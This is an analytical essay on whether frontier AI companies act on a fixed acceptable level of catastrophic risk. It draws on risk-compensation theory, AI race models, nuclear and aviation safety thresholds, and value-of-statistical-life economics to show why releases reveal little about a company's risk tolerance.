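# Do frontier AI leaders act on a stable acceptable level of catastrophic risk?

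## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and they continue to build it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of the most severe harms, from mass casualties to human extinction. Authors differ on which harms count as catastrophic, so what a risk estimate means depends on the definition behind it.

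At a Washington conference on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for a personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go really, really well at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Four months later he published a 38-page essay about the danger of civilization-scale damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the warning and, in the same sentence, called him the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business.

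This is not contradictory on its face. Someone who sees a 75% chance of a very good outcome may think the risk is worth taking, or that others will take it anyway. But the number doesn't show whether Anthropic would have behaved differently had it been 5% or 50%, which is what an outsider would most want to know. If some number would make the company stop, it has a limit, and one can ask how high that limit is and whether it stays the same from one model to the next. Otherwise, its decisions depend on something other than the estimated risk.

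A few people make these decisions, and some of them know each other well. Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI under Sam Altman, its chief executive, before he left to start Anthropic, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Sundar Pichai runs Google, which owns Google DeepMind, the laboratory that grew out of a company Demis Hassabis co-founded. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Boards and committees also have a say. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. So "the company's attitude to risk" is shorthand for the outcome of an argument among several people who may not agree.

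### Four explanations

Suppose engineers at one of these companies find a way to halve the chance that a new model escapes human control. What does the company do with the improvement?

A company that makes its AI safer may use the added safety to build more capable systems. A company with a *risk target* keeps its risk at a fixed level and pursues as much capability as that level allows, just as a driver who accepts a certain amount of danger goes slowly on ice and speeds up when the road dries. Suppose such a company tolerates a 2% chance of disaster (an invented figure) and its engineers reduce the chance to 1%. The company then builds a more capable system, or builds it sooner, until the chance is back near 2%.

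A company with a *capability target* aims to build a model that can do certain things, often by a certain date, such as a human researcher's job by the end of the decade. The engineers' discovery doesn't change its plan, so the chance of disaster falls to 1% and stays there. After good news like this, the company is safer than one with a risk target. But if the engineers had found that the danger was twice what they thought, it would carry on as before, while a company with a risk target would slow down.

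Under a *relative risk rule*, a company may go ahead if its own model adds little to the danger that other developers would create anyway. The rule sets no limit on the total danger. Even if that danger were enormous, the company could go ahead because staying out would hardly reduce it. The risk the company tolerates therefore depends on what its rivals do, and a reckless release by a competitor allows the company to be less careful with its own.

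The company may also have *no coherent target*. It might delay one model after a week of bad press and release the next because a rival has just released one. A few such decisions can easily look like a policy to someone who wants to find one. The lack of a coherent target is probably the sensible starting assumption, since each of the other explanations requires a large organisation to behave consistently for years, through changes of staff, investors and products.

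Companies may mix these. A firm could keep a hard limit on help with biological weapons while working toward a target date for automating research, and its chief executive could describe both policies in terms of competition with rivals.

The difference determines how much safety research is worth. Trammell (2024), in *notes on risk compensation*, starts from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation, and Trammell asks when an AI company would do the same. If the company decides how capable a model to build before outsiders add safety work, that work lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the company sees the safety work first, it may choose to build a more capable model, which can cancel some or all of the reduction in risk, or even raise the risk overall.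 He suggests human feedback training as a possible recent example. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. This makes models more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

Trammell does not know whether the effect is large for AI, and one person who replied to him gave a good reason to think it is small at present. A developer that already builds as fast as it can cannot speed up when its models become safer, so faster development would not offset the benefit of safety work. Trammell accepted that developers showed little restraint in 2024. He expected this to change if they came within reach of systems with enormous potential benefits and a large risk, because they would then have a reason to hold back, and safety work would give them a reason to stop holding back.

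The four explanations therefore call for different remedies from people who fund safety research or write laws. If a company has a risk target, the useful remedy is to make it accept less risk. If it has a capability target, it needs better safety methods soon, because it will reach that target on schedule with whatever methods exist. If it follows a relative risk rule, the remedy is an agreement that binds all the rivals at once, since one company's restraint would do little to change what the others do.

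### Which risk

A company that claims to accept only a certain level of risk has to say which kind of risk it means. For a model that could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, the *absolute risk* is the total chance that someone uses the model to start an outbreak, regardless of what other models are available. *Residual risk* is what remains after the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds relative to some baseline. If a rival already sells a model that would help the amateur almost as much, the marginal risk is small even when the absolute risk is large.

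Most mature safety-critical industries judge residual risk against limits set in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. These organisations do not agree on the baseline. Some compare a model with what a human expert could do, and others with the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

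A moving baseline lets risk accumulate without anyone breaking the rule. If each release may carry a tenth more risk than the one before it, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues note that this is usually called the "boiling frog". They also cite a precedent for judging risk by comparison. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That principle allows no increase, so a developer that permits itself a small addition with each release has adopted a looser standard.

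### Limits in other industries

Some dangerous industries have a written figure for how much risk is tolerable. In Britain, the practice goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, which it did in HSE (1988).

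The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, uses two thresholds for one person's risk of death from accidents at a site. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets the upper threshold at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower at 1 in 1,000,000 a year. ONR regards a risk above the upper threshold as unacceptable. It regards a risk below the lower one as "broadly acceptable", and inspectors turn to other matters. In between, the operator must show that it has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. (Ziosi and colleagues quote the same figures "per plant-year", but ONR's text applies them to one person's risk from everything on the site.) Separate, stricter thresholds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 a year apply to accidents that kill 100 people or more.

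ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of a new edition that keeps the same numbers, allows a plant over the line to continue operating only if the operator can demonstrate that no reasonably practicable way exists to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as is practicable. Failing that, they should consider shutting the plant. The lines have no legal force. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the numbers to decide where to look hardest.

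Aviation also has a figure for catastrophic failures, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines as those that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The maker must also show that no single failure could cause the catastrophe, and the FAA treats a calculation that meets the figure as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily proof.

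Amodei's 25% can be compared only roughly with these numbers. Spread evenly over 25 years, it comes to a little over 1% a year, more than a thousand times ONR's upper line for an accident with 100 deaths. But ONR's lines apply to a single site, whereas Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, including his competitors. He did not say how many deaths, if any, "really, really badly" implied. Nuclear engineers add up the estimated frequencies of particular faults, but nobody has a list of faults for a technology that does not exist yet. Inside an AI laboratory, people may use a figure of 10% to express what Axios called "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", and the same is presumably true of 25%.

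The operator of a British nuclear reactor knows before anything goes wrong how much estimated risk its regulator will consider too much. But when the head of an AI company puts the risk at 25%, an outsider cannot tell whether that is above or below his limit.

### How AI companies write their limits

AI companies do publish other kinds of limits. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. For example, a company might promise to test every major new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. Most of these policies are based on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the point at which a model could give someone with no scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches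 it, the company is supposed to protect the model better against theft, or restrict who can use it and for what.

Thresholds are practical because a company can test whether a model is able to explain a laboratory procedure. Estimating the chance that somebody will use the explanation to kill people next year is harder, because the company would have to guess how many would-be attackers there are, how competent they are and who is watching them. Ziosi and colleagues object that a threshold is therefore only a proxy for risk. It mainly captures whether a harm is possible and omits much of what determines how likely it is, including facts about the attackers. They add that a company finds it harder to justify a safeguard, or to judge how strong it should be, without a concrete accident in mind. Several researchers have proposed changes, such as tying each threshold to detailed scenarios and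 numerical bands of risk.

A speed limit has the same weakness. Driving at thirty miles an hour is more dangerous outside a school as children leave than on an empty road, so a driver who never exceeds the limit may still be taking more risk this year than last. Similarly, a developer could respect every threshold in its framework while the absolute risk from its models rose, because ten times as many people were using them or because the safeguards had weakened. A developer with a steady risk target would have to notice that increase and slow down, whereas one with a capability target could publish the same thresholds, keep to them, and continue.

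## Models of what a developer aims at, and what each predicts

The idea that an AI company might hold its risk steady comes from research on car drivers. In his 1975 work on risk compensation, Peltzman examined the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that American law had begun to require in new cars. He concluded that the equipment had little effect on the highway death rate, and that more of the dead may have been pedestrians.

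In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a theory he called risk homeostasis, in which each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to stay near it, as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. If he was right, better brakes and wider roads change the accident rate only briefly, and the lasting way to make roads safer is to make people want less risk. Peltzman's model doesn't assume a target. Drivers weigh the time they save against the chance of a crash, and when their cars become safer they may have fewer accidents, the same number or more.

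The main objection to Wilde is that nobody can measure drivers' target level of risk separately from the driving it is supposed to explain. A supporter can say that a new law also lowered the target if accidents fall, or that the target stayed the same if they don't. Explaining an AI company's releases by its "risk appetite" can be circular in the same way when the releases are the only evidence for that appetite.

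The evidence for Peltzman's weaker claim is mixed. Many later studies found little or no compensation, but Trammell doubts that they settle the matter, because drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer. He also repeats an old thought experiment: people would surely drive more carefully if the law banned seat belts and required a metal spike on every steering wheel. The evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. That makes sense, because a little extra speed can win a race but saves a commuter only a minute or two.

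### One developer and no rivals

Trammell's model applies this reasoning to a single AI developer. Outsiders first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The developer sees it and then chooses how capable a system to build, *C*. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe is

P = e^(−C/S)

so capability lowers the chance of survival and safety work raises it. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k. Here *k* is how much better life without AI is, in the developer's eyes, than the catastrophe. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so one more unit of C is one more unit of benefit. The developer picks the C that gives the highest expected value:

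(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

A small increase in capability raises the value of survival at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, where the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1). If S is smaller than k, the developer builds nothing. The table shows the results as outsiders do more safety work.

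| Safety work (S) | Chance of survival, k = 0 | Chance of survival, k = 1 | Chance of survival, k = 1 and C no higher than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 37% | 42% | 69% |

When k is zero, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe. If safety work doubles, the developer doubles capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. The developer has no target level of risk. It maximises its expected payoff each time, and the risk happens to come out the same. An outsider who watched it for years would still conclude that it kept returning to a target of 63% risk. The 37% comes from the shape of the survival curve, and Trammell mentions another curve for which the figure settles at two-thirds.

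Few people think ordinary life is as bad as extinction, so a positive k is more realistic, but it gives a worse result. With k at 1 and one unit of safety work, AI is so dangerous that the developer builds nothing and everybody survives. With two units, a modest system becomes worth the risk, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. With four, the developer builds a more capable system and the chance falls to 47%, although it would have risen to 78% if the developer had kept the modest one. Trammell compares this with aviation, where fewer planes would crash if they were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, because nobody would fly.

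With still more safety work, the chance of survival levels off, at 39% with twenty units and 38% with forty. So even a developer that values ordinary life appears, late in the process, to be holding its risk steady. One way to tell it from a developer with a real risk target would be to change what it has to lose. If k rose from 1 to 2 with four units of safety work in place, the maximising developer would build less and the chance of survival would rise from 47% to 61%, while a developer with a fixed target would carry on as before. But observers can't see k, which is one reason it is hard to infer preferences from choices.

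The last column of the table adds a ceiling on capability. At any given time, a developer can usefully build only so much, either because of engineering limits or because a bigger system would cost more than it earned. The ceiling changes nothing until the developer reaches it. After that, extra safety work no longer leads the developer to build more, so the chance of survival recovers to 69% at eight units. This also happened in aviation. Once airlines were flying about as fast and as often as was worthwhile, further safety improvements simply reduced crashes.

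A maximising developer at the ceiling builds the same system whether safety work stands at five units or eight, so it looks like a developer with a capability target. The two would act differently if the danger were large enough. If the safety work turned out to be worth only two units, the maximising developer would cut capability from 3 to 1, while a developer with a capability target would still build at 3.

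So the size of the effect depends on how far safety concerns hold a developer below the ceiling. If developers show as little restraint as Trammell thought they did in 2024, they are near the bottom right of the table, where safety work reduces risk in the ordinary way.

All this assumes that the developer knows how dangerous its system is. Suppose it believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have. With k at zero, it then builds twice as much as it otherwise would. It believes the risk is steady at 63%, but the true risk is 86%, however much safety work anyone does. A company could therefore sincerely hold its estimated risk constant while the true risk is far higher.

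### Racing against others

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the teams know one another's skill, the leader takes more risk when its lead is smaller. Its safety level equals its lead in skill divided by "enmity", which runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

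At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. Its values and the technology haven't changed, but it can no longer be as cautious and still stay ahead. A company that behaves this way has no fixed level of acceptable risk for an outsider to discover.

Rivalry can even make companies pursue something they expect to harm them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to them of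 reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Nobody knows whether today's handful of developers is above or below that level.

The reason, Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. To use invented figures, suppose winning is worth 10 to a company, it would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if anyone builds the system. Even a company certain to win would expect to lose 12 (80% of 10, minus 20% of 100). But if a rival will build the system regardless, the company expects to lose 20 by staying out and only 16 by joining with an even chance of winning. So it joins, although it would much rather that nobody built the system.

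The answer changes if the company's entry makes the race noticeably more dangerous. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%, the company would expect to lose a little over 21, so it would stay out. Its decision depends mostly on the danger it adds and hardly at all on the total danger. A company pursuing only its own interests would therefore follow something very close to a relative risk rule.

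A frightening test result may not be enough to stop such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines a "suicide region" as the conditions under which firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. In its model, a higher catastrophic risk makes this region larger. Part of the increase presumably comes from races that would have happened anyway, which now carry an expected loss because the catastrophe is worse, but the firms in them still don't stop. Well-designed legal liability could deter them by making unsafe deployment more expensive for the firm responsible.

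Economists disagree about whether more competitors make things worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that adding competitors beyond the first two usually helps, because in a crowded contest a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins. The Chicago paper, which he co-authored a year later, uses a different set-up and reaches the opposite conclusion. The result evidently depends on what a firm gives up to go faster. In the earlier model caution only weakens the product, while in the later one safety and speed compete for the same money and staff.

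In Polborn's 2025 model, the least careful player determines the danger to everyone, so a player that is more careful than the others reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the players therefore choose the same level of restraint, and the player most eager to win sets that level. If the industry works roughly like this, a chief executive who is terrified of catastrophe and one who barely thinks about it would run their companies in much the same way, so we could not tell from their behaviour which one was worried.

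Yet at least one leader of a dangerous race is said to have had a numerical limit. According to a history of the Manhattan Project that Polborn quotes, some of the physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists' model of the explosion was right. A company with a risk target for AI would have the same difficulty.

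### What it takes to slow down

Several AI leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask when such a statement would be true. Two firms develop a technology, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 5%, at a 1% risk of ending everything. The firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, the risk for another month reaches 6%, and the firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. A promise to pause if others pause is therefore sincere only in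 the later phase. Until someone offers that agreement, an outsider can't tell from the promise which phase the firm is in.

In the later phase, if each firm would notice at once that the other had stopped, neither goes past the point where both want to stop, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If each would notice only after a long delay, the firms may race until disaster strikes. If each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, they always race until disaster strikes.

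This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about who is ahead makes a race more dangerous, because Fudenberg and Koh are concerned with information about who has stopped. A leader that knows its rivals' skill can see how much caution it must give up to stay ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and skill levels spread between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% when everybody knows everyone's. A company could want its rivals to know that it had paused and still have good reason to hide how capable its best model was.

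Without an agreement, one firm might slow down first. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if that firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, the others slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown. If the prize for leading is small compared with what every surviving firm keeps, they may respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

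Gan's model has three laboratories, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as an illustration. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratories together chose one pace to suit their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 6%. The laboratories want the same things in both cases, but a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 33 times as much as the group would require. Most of that difference arises because the laboratories are competing for the prize, and the rest because each counts only its own share of the harm.

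In this model, laboratories respond to a safety improvement by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit. That is much less than in Trammell's model without a ceiling, where the reaction cancels all of the benefit or more. It also fits neither a strict risk target, under which the whole benefit would disappear, nor a strict capability target, under which none of it would.

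### Predictions

A developer that only maximises its own payoff can therefore appear to have a risk target, a capability target or a relative risk rule, depending on its circumstances. The table below describes what each kind of company does under a few assumptions, whatever its motive.

The table assumes that a risk target limits only the danger from the company's own models, so a rival's progress makes no difference to it. If the target instead limited the total danger to the world, the company would have to slow down to offset a reckless rival, and could speed up if rivals reached an agreement. The table also assumes that a capability target is a particular ability by a particular date. A company that aimed instead to be first would speed up when a rival pulled ahead.

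If a company follows a relative risk rule, the effect of a safety improvement depends on whose models become safer. If only its own do, they add less to the danger than before, and the rule lets it take more risk. If it publishes the method and its rivals adopt it, their models become safer too, and the rule allows little or no additional risk. Likewise, a discovery that all advanced models are more dangerous than anyone thought may leave the comparison between them unchanged.

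A company with no coherent target can match any single entry in the table by chance. This incoherence becomes apparent only over time, as the company responds to similar events in different ways.

Bad news about safety is a better test than good news, because a company already at full speed cannot speed up in response to good news. An agreement to slow down would be the most informative test, because it would separate companies that race only because of their rivals from those that would race anyway. There has been no such agreement. The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

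| Explanation | Safety improves | Measured danger rises | A rival pulls ahead | Rivals agree to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk target | Builds more, or sooner, until risk is back at its usual level | Slows or adds safeguards until risk is back at its usual level | Keeps its pace | Keeps its pace, which its own limit already sets |
| Capability target | Keeps its plan, and risk falls | Keeps its plan, and risk rises | Keeps its plan | Refuses, or breaks the agreement, if slowing would mean missing the date |
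| Relative risk rule | May go further if only its own models become safer | Slows if only its own models are more dangerous, and continues if rivals' models are equally so | May accept more risk, because its own model now adds less | Slows too, because its own model would now add more |
| No coherent target | No consistent response | Slows on one occasion and continues on another, depending on publicity or money | Sometimes hurries a release and sometimes doesn't | May join, and may leave when the pressures change |

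## What behaviour can reveal about risk tolerance

Wilde's critics objected that the only evidence for a driver's target level of risk was the driving the theory tried to explain. Economists who study dangerous jobs try to avoid this circularity by measuring the danger and the reward separately. They then work out how much money people want in exchange for a little more danger, and express this as the *value of a statistical life*.

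### Putting a price on danger

*Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter, 2006) defines a person's value of a statistical life as ΔW/ΔP, where ΔW is the least extra wealth the person would accept for an increase of ΔP in their chance of death. This isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die, since most people would give up everything they own to avoid certain death.

*Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) reports that about 1 in 25,000 American private-sector workers dies on the job each year, and that the median American estimate of the value of a statistical life is about $10 million. Dividing $10 million by 25,000 shows that a typical worker earns roughly $400 more a year than they would in an otherwise identical job with no risk of death. Among 25,000 such workers, the extra pay comes to $10 million a year,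 and on average one of them dies on the job each year.

No payslip lists the payment for danger separately, so economists estimate it by comparing the wages of many workers:

ln(wage) = a + b × risk + other factors

The other factors include education, experience and how physically hard the job is. The number *b* is the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000 workers a year. Suppose *b* is 0.002 and a worker earns $50,000 a year. One more death per 100,000 then goes with an extra $100 in annual pay, and $100 for each of 100,000 workers is again $10 million. Governments use such figures to decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), so a safer road junction that prevents one death is worth building if it costs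 less than that.

Inferring risk tolerance from behaviour works best when many people make similar choices, know the danger and receive a measurable reward. Labour economists come reasonably close to these conditions. Kniesner and Viscusi describe a federal census of fatal injuries that lets researchers calculate death rates for 720 combinations of industry and occupation. They also cite a survey of chemical workers whose own estimates of their risk matched the industry's injury rate.

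Even so, the results are disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, sides with the economist Peter Dorman, who doubts that such studies have shown that workers get higher pay for more dangerous jobs. Ashenfelter cites one study in which more than half of the calculations linked greater danger to *lower* pay. One likely reason is that people with good prospects tend to get safer, better-paid jobs. Kniesner and Viscusi reply that such criticism concerns older, cruder risk data. But even among the best American estimates they report, the 95th percentile is about 15 times the 5th.

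An AI developer meets almost none of the conditions for inferring risk tolerance from behaviour. It makes only a few major release decisions a year. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones. The reward is a mixture of revenue, prestige and hoped-for cures for diseases, rather than an hourly wage. The size of the risk is also a problem, because Viscusi and Aldy (2003) warn in *The Value of a Statistical Life* that the trade-off between wages and risk holds only for small changes in risk. A worker who takes $400 for a 1 in 25,000 chance of death would probably not take $2.5 million for a 1 in 4 chance, although the ratio of money to risk is the same. They also found a few studies of how workers perceive the risks of their jobs, but none of how firms perceive them.

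### What a decision to go ahead implies

We can still ask what a company's decision would imply if we knew its estimate of the danger. Suppose a new system causes a catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise succeeds. Let *B* be the gain from success and *L* the loss from catastrophe, both compared with not building the system. The expected value of building it is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

The company should go ahead if this is above zero, which is the same as

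p < B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the highest risk worth taking. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the limit is 10%. Rearranging the inequality shows that a decision to go ahead implies the company puts L/B below (1 − p)/p.

| Company's estimate of *p* | L/B if it goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1 |
| 25% | Below 3 |
| 5% | Below 19 |
| 1% | Below 99 |

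A company that goes ahead at a 25% risk of catastrophe must think that catastrophe is less than three times as bad as success is good. At a 5% risk, it could think catastrophe is up to 19 times as bad. Someone who thinks human extinction is a thousand times as bad as success is good should stop at any risk above about 0.1%.

Behaviour can only put bounds on a company's risk tolerance. Suppose two companies both estimate the risk at 5% and go ahead, but one would have stopped at 6% and the other would have carried on at 60%. They behave identically, although the second would accept ten times as much risk.

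When people knowingly accept an ordinary risk, their choice also reveals only an upper limit on how much they value a life. In 1987 Congress allowed American states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour, and 40 of the 47 states with such roads did. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million. If the states knew the trade-off, they valued a life at no more than $1.54 million, but the decision alone can't show whether the figure was $1.5 million or $150,000.

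A refusal puts an upper bound on the risk a company will accept. If a company goes ahead at 5% and stops at 10%, its limit lies between the two, and *L*/*B* lies between 9 and 19. This comparison works only if the two systems are about equally valuable, because a larger *B* raises the limit. A company might reasonably accept more risk for a system that could cure cancer than for one that writes better advertisements.

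Amodei's 25% doesn't fit directly into the inequality, because the relevant figure for Anthropic's decision is the risk its own participation adds. If that is one percentage point, going ahead is compatible with an L/B far higher than 3.

### Why the same release fits many explanations

In a reply to Gelman's post, Dorman objects to economists who claim to have found a mechanism when their data are merely consistent with it. A series of AI releases is consistent with almost any attitude to risk, partly because outsiders don't know what the company believed at the time.

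After the Challenger disaster in 1986, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2008) quotes his remark that the managers' figure would allow a launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. By the inequality, an engineer who approved a launch must have thought losing the shuttle was less than 99 times as bad as a successful flight was good. A manager could have thought it almost 100,000 times as bad, and so cared far more about the crew than the engineer did, and still approved the same launch.

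More observation doesn't solve this problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't uniquely separate what it wants from how it decides, even if we choose the simplest explanation of its behaviour. A company that keeps releasing dangerous models may understand the danger and accept it, or it may care a great deal about the danger but misjudge it. An observer can't tell which is true without an assumption that goes beyond the company's behaviour. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) shows that choices can be enough to identify preferences given one such assumption, that people reinterpret what they want to justify what they have already done.

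Beliefs may also depend on preferences. In Bénabou's model, people enjoy expecting their joint project to go well, and can ignore bad news about it. If a colleague's overconfidence is likely to hurt them, the truth is more painful, so they are more likely to ignore it too. If they benefit from it, they are more likely to be realistic. Employees usually depend on their leaders more than the leaders depend on them, so in the model denial spreads from leaders to employees. If AI companies work like this, a low estimate of the danger from the staff is weak support for a low estimate from the chief executive. The company's estimate could also fall just when it most wants to launch something.

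Asking chief executives about their risk tolerance is not a reliable way to learn it, because their answers also reach investors, regulators and possible recruits. A high risk estimate can make the product sound powerful or support a call for regulation, and a low one can reassure customers. The executive may sincerely believe either estimate. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* adds that the reason a person gives to a researcher may differ from the one they give themselves.

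Private gains also make it hard to infer a leader's risk tolerance from behaviour. Ashenfelter likes the speed-limit case because the drivers who saved time were also the ones who might die. With AI, a few people receive much of the profit and everybody shares the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad for the world as success would be good. For a chief executive who expects a fortune and a place in history, it might be only 10 times as bad, even counting the loss of his own life and family. The highest risk worth taking would then be about 9% for him and about 0.1% for the world. If he went ahead at 5%, he would be following his own interests, and we would learn very little about how much he valued anyone else's life. Outsiders can look up an executive's shares, but they can't measure how much he wants to be the person who built the first superhuman machine.

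The record of decisions is also short, and it is lopsided because releases are public but a company can abandon a model early without telling anyone. Ashenfelter describes a similar bias in studies of wages, which include the terms on which people took a risk but usually not the offers that others turned down. Even a known refusal may not show that a company considered the risk too high. *Preference Identification* (2018) allows for a person who would be willing to choose an option but doesn't happen to choose it. A company might likewise shelve a model it considered safe enough, because the model was too expensive to run.

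Comparing a company's fast releases with its slow ones won't help much in measuring the risk of hurrying. Ashenfelter notes that speed and deaths are almost unrelated across American roads. This is because people drive faster where the road is safe, which hides the danger of speed. Similarly, an AI company presumably releases models faster when it considers them safe, so a good safety record among its fastest releases wouldn't show that hurrying is safe.

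Test results are also hard to interpret because the developer writes its own thresholds and usually runs the tests. A model that scores below a threshold may be safe, or the threshold may be too high or the test too weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company's published policy stated its risk tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance at all, at 22%, and almost every company scored below 10%.

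### Can a company have a preference?

All of this treats a company as if it were one person. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treated states the same way when they wrote that those with higher speed limits must have valued the saved hours more than the lost lives. Gelman said this sounded like a parody of economics. He objected to the idea that states have values, and to inferring the public's preferences from a policy that legislators had negotiated. Congress had introduced the 55-mile-an-hour limit in 1974 to save fuel, so a state's vote on it wasn't necessarily a judgement about safety.

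A company can sometimes be treated as a single person with one risk limit. For example, a board's five directors might vote on each new model and agree on how dangerous it is, but differ in the highest risk they would accept: 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. A majority would approve any model with a risk below 10% and reject any above it, so the board would behave like one person with a limit of 10%. If the director with the 5% limit left and the replacement would accept 30%, the board's limit would rise to 20%, although nobody had changed their mind. A company's limit can therefore stay the same for years and then change when one director is replaced.

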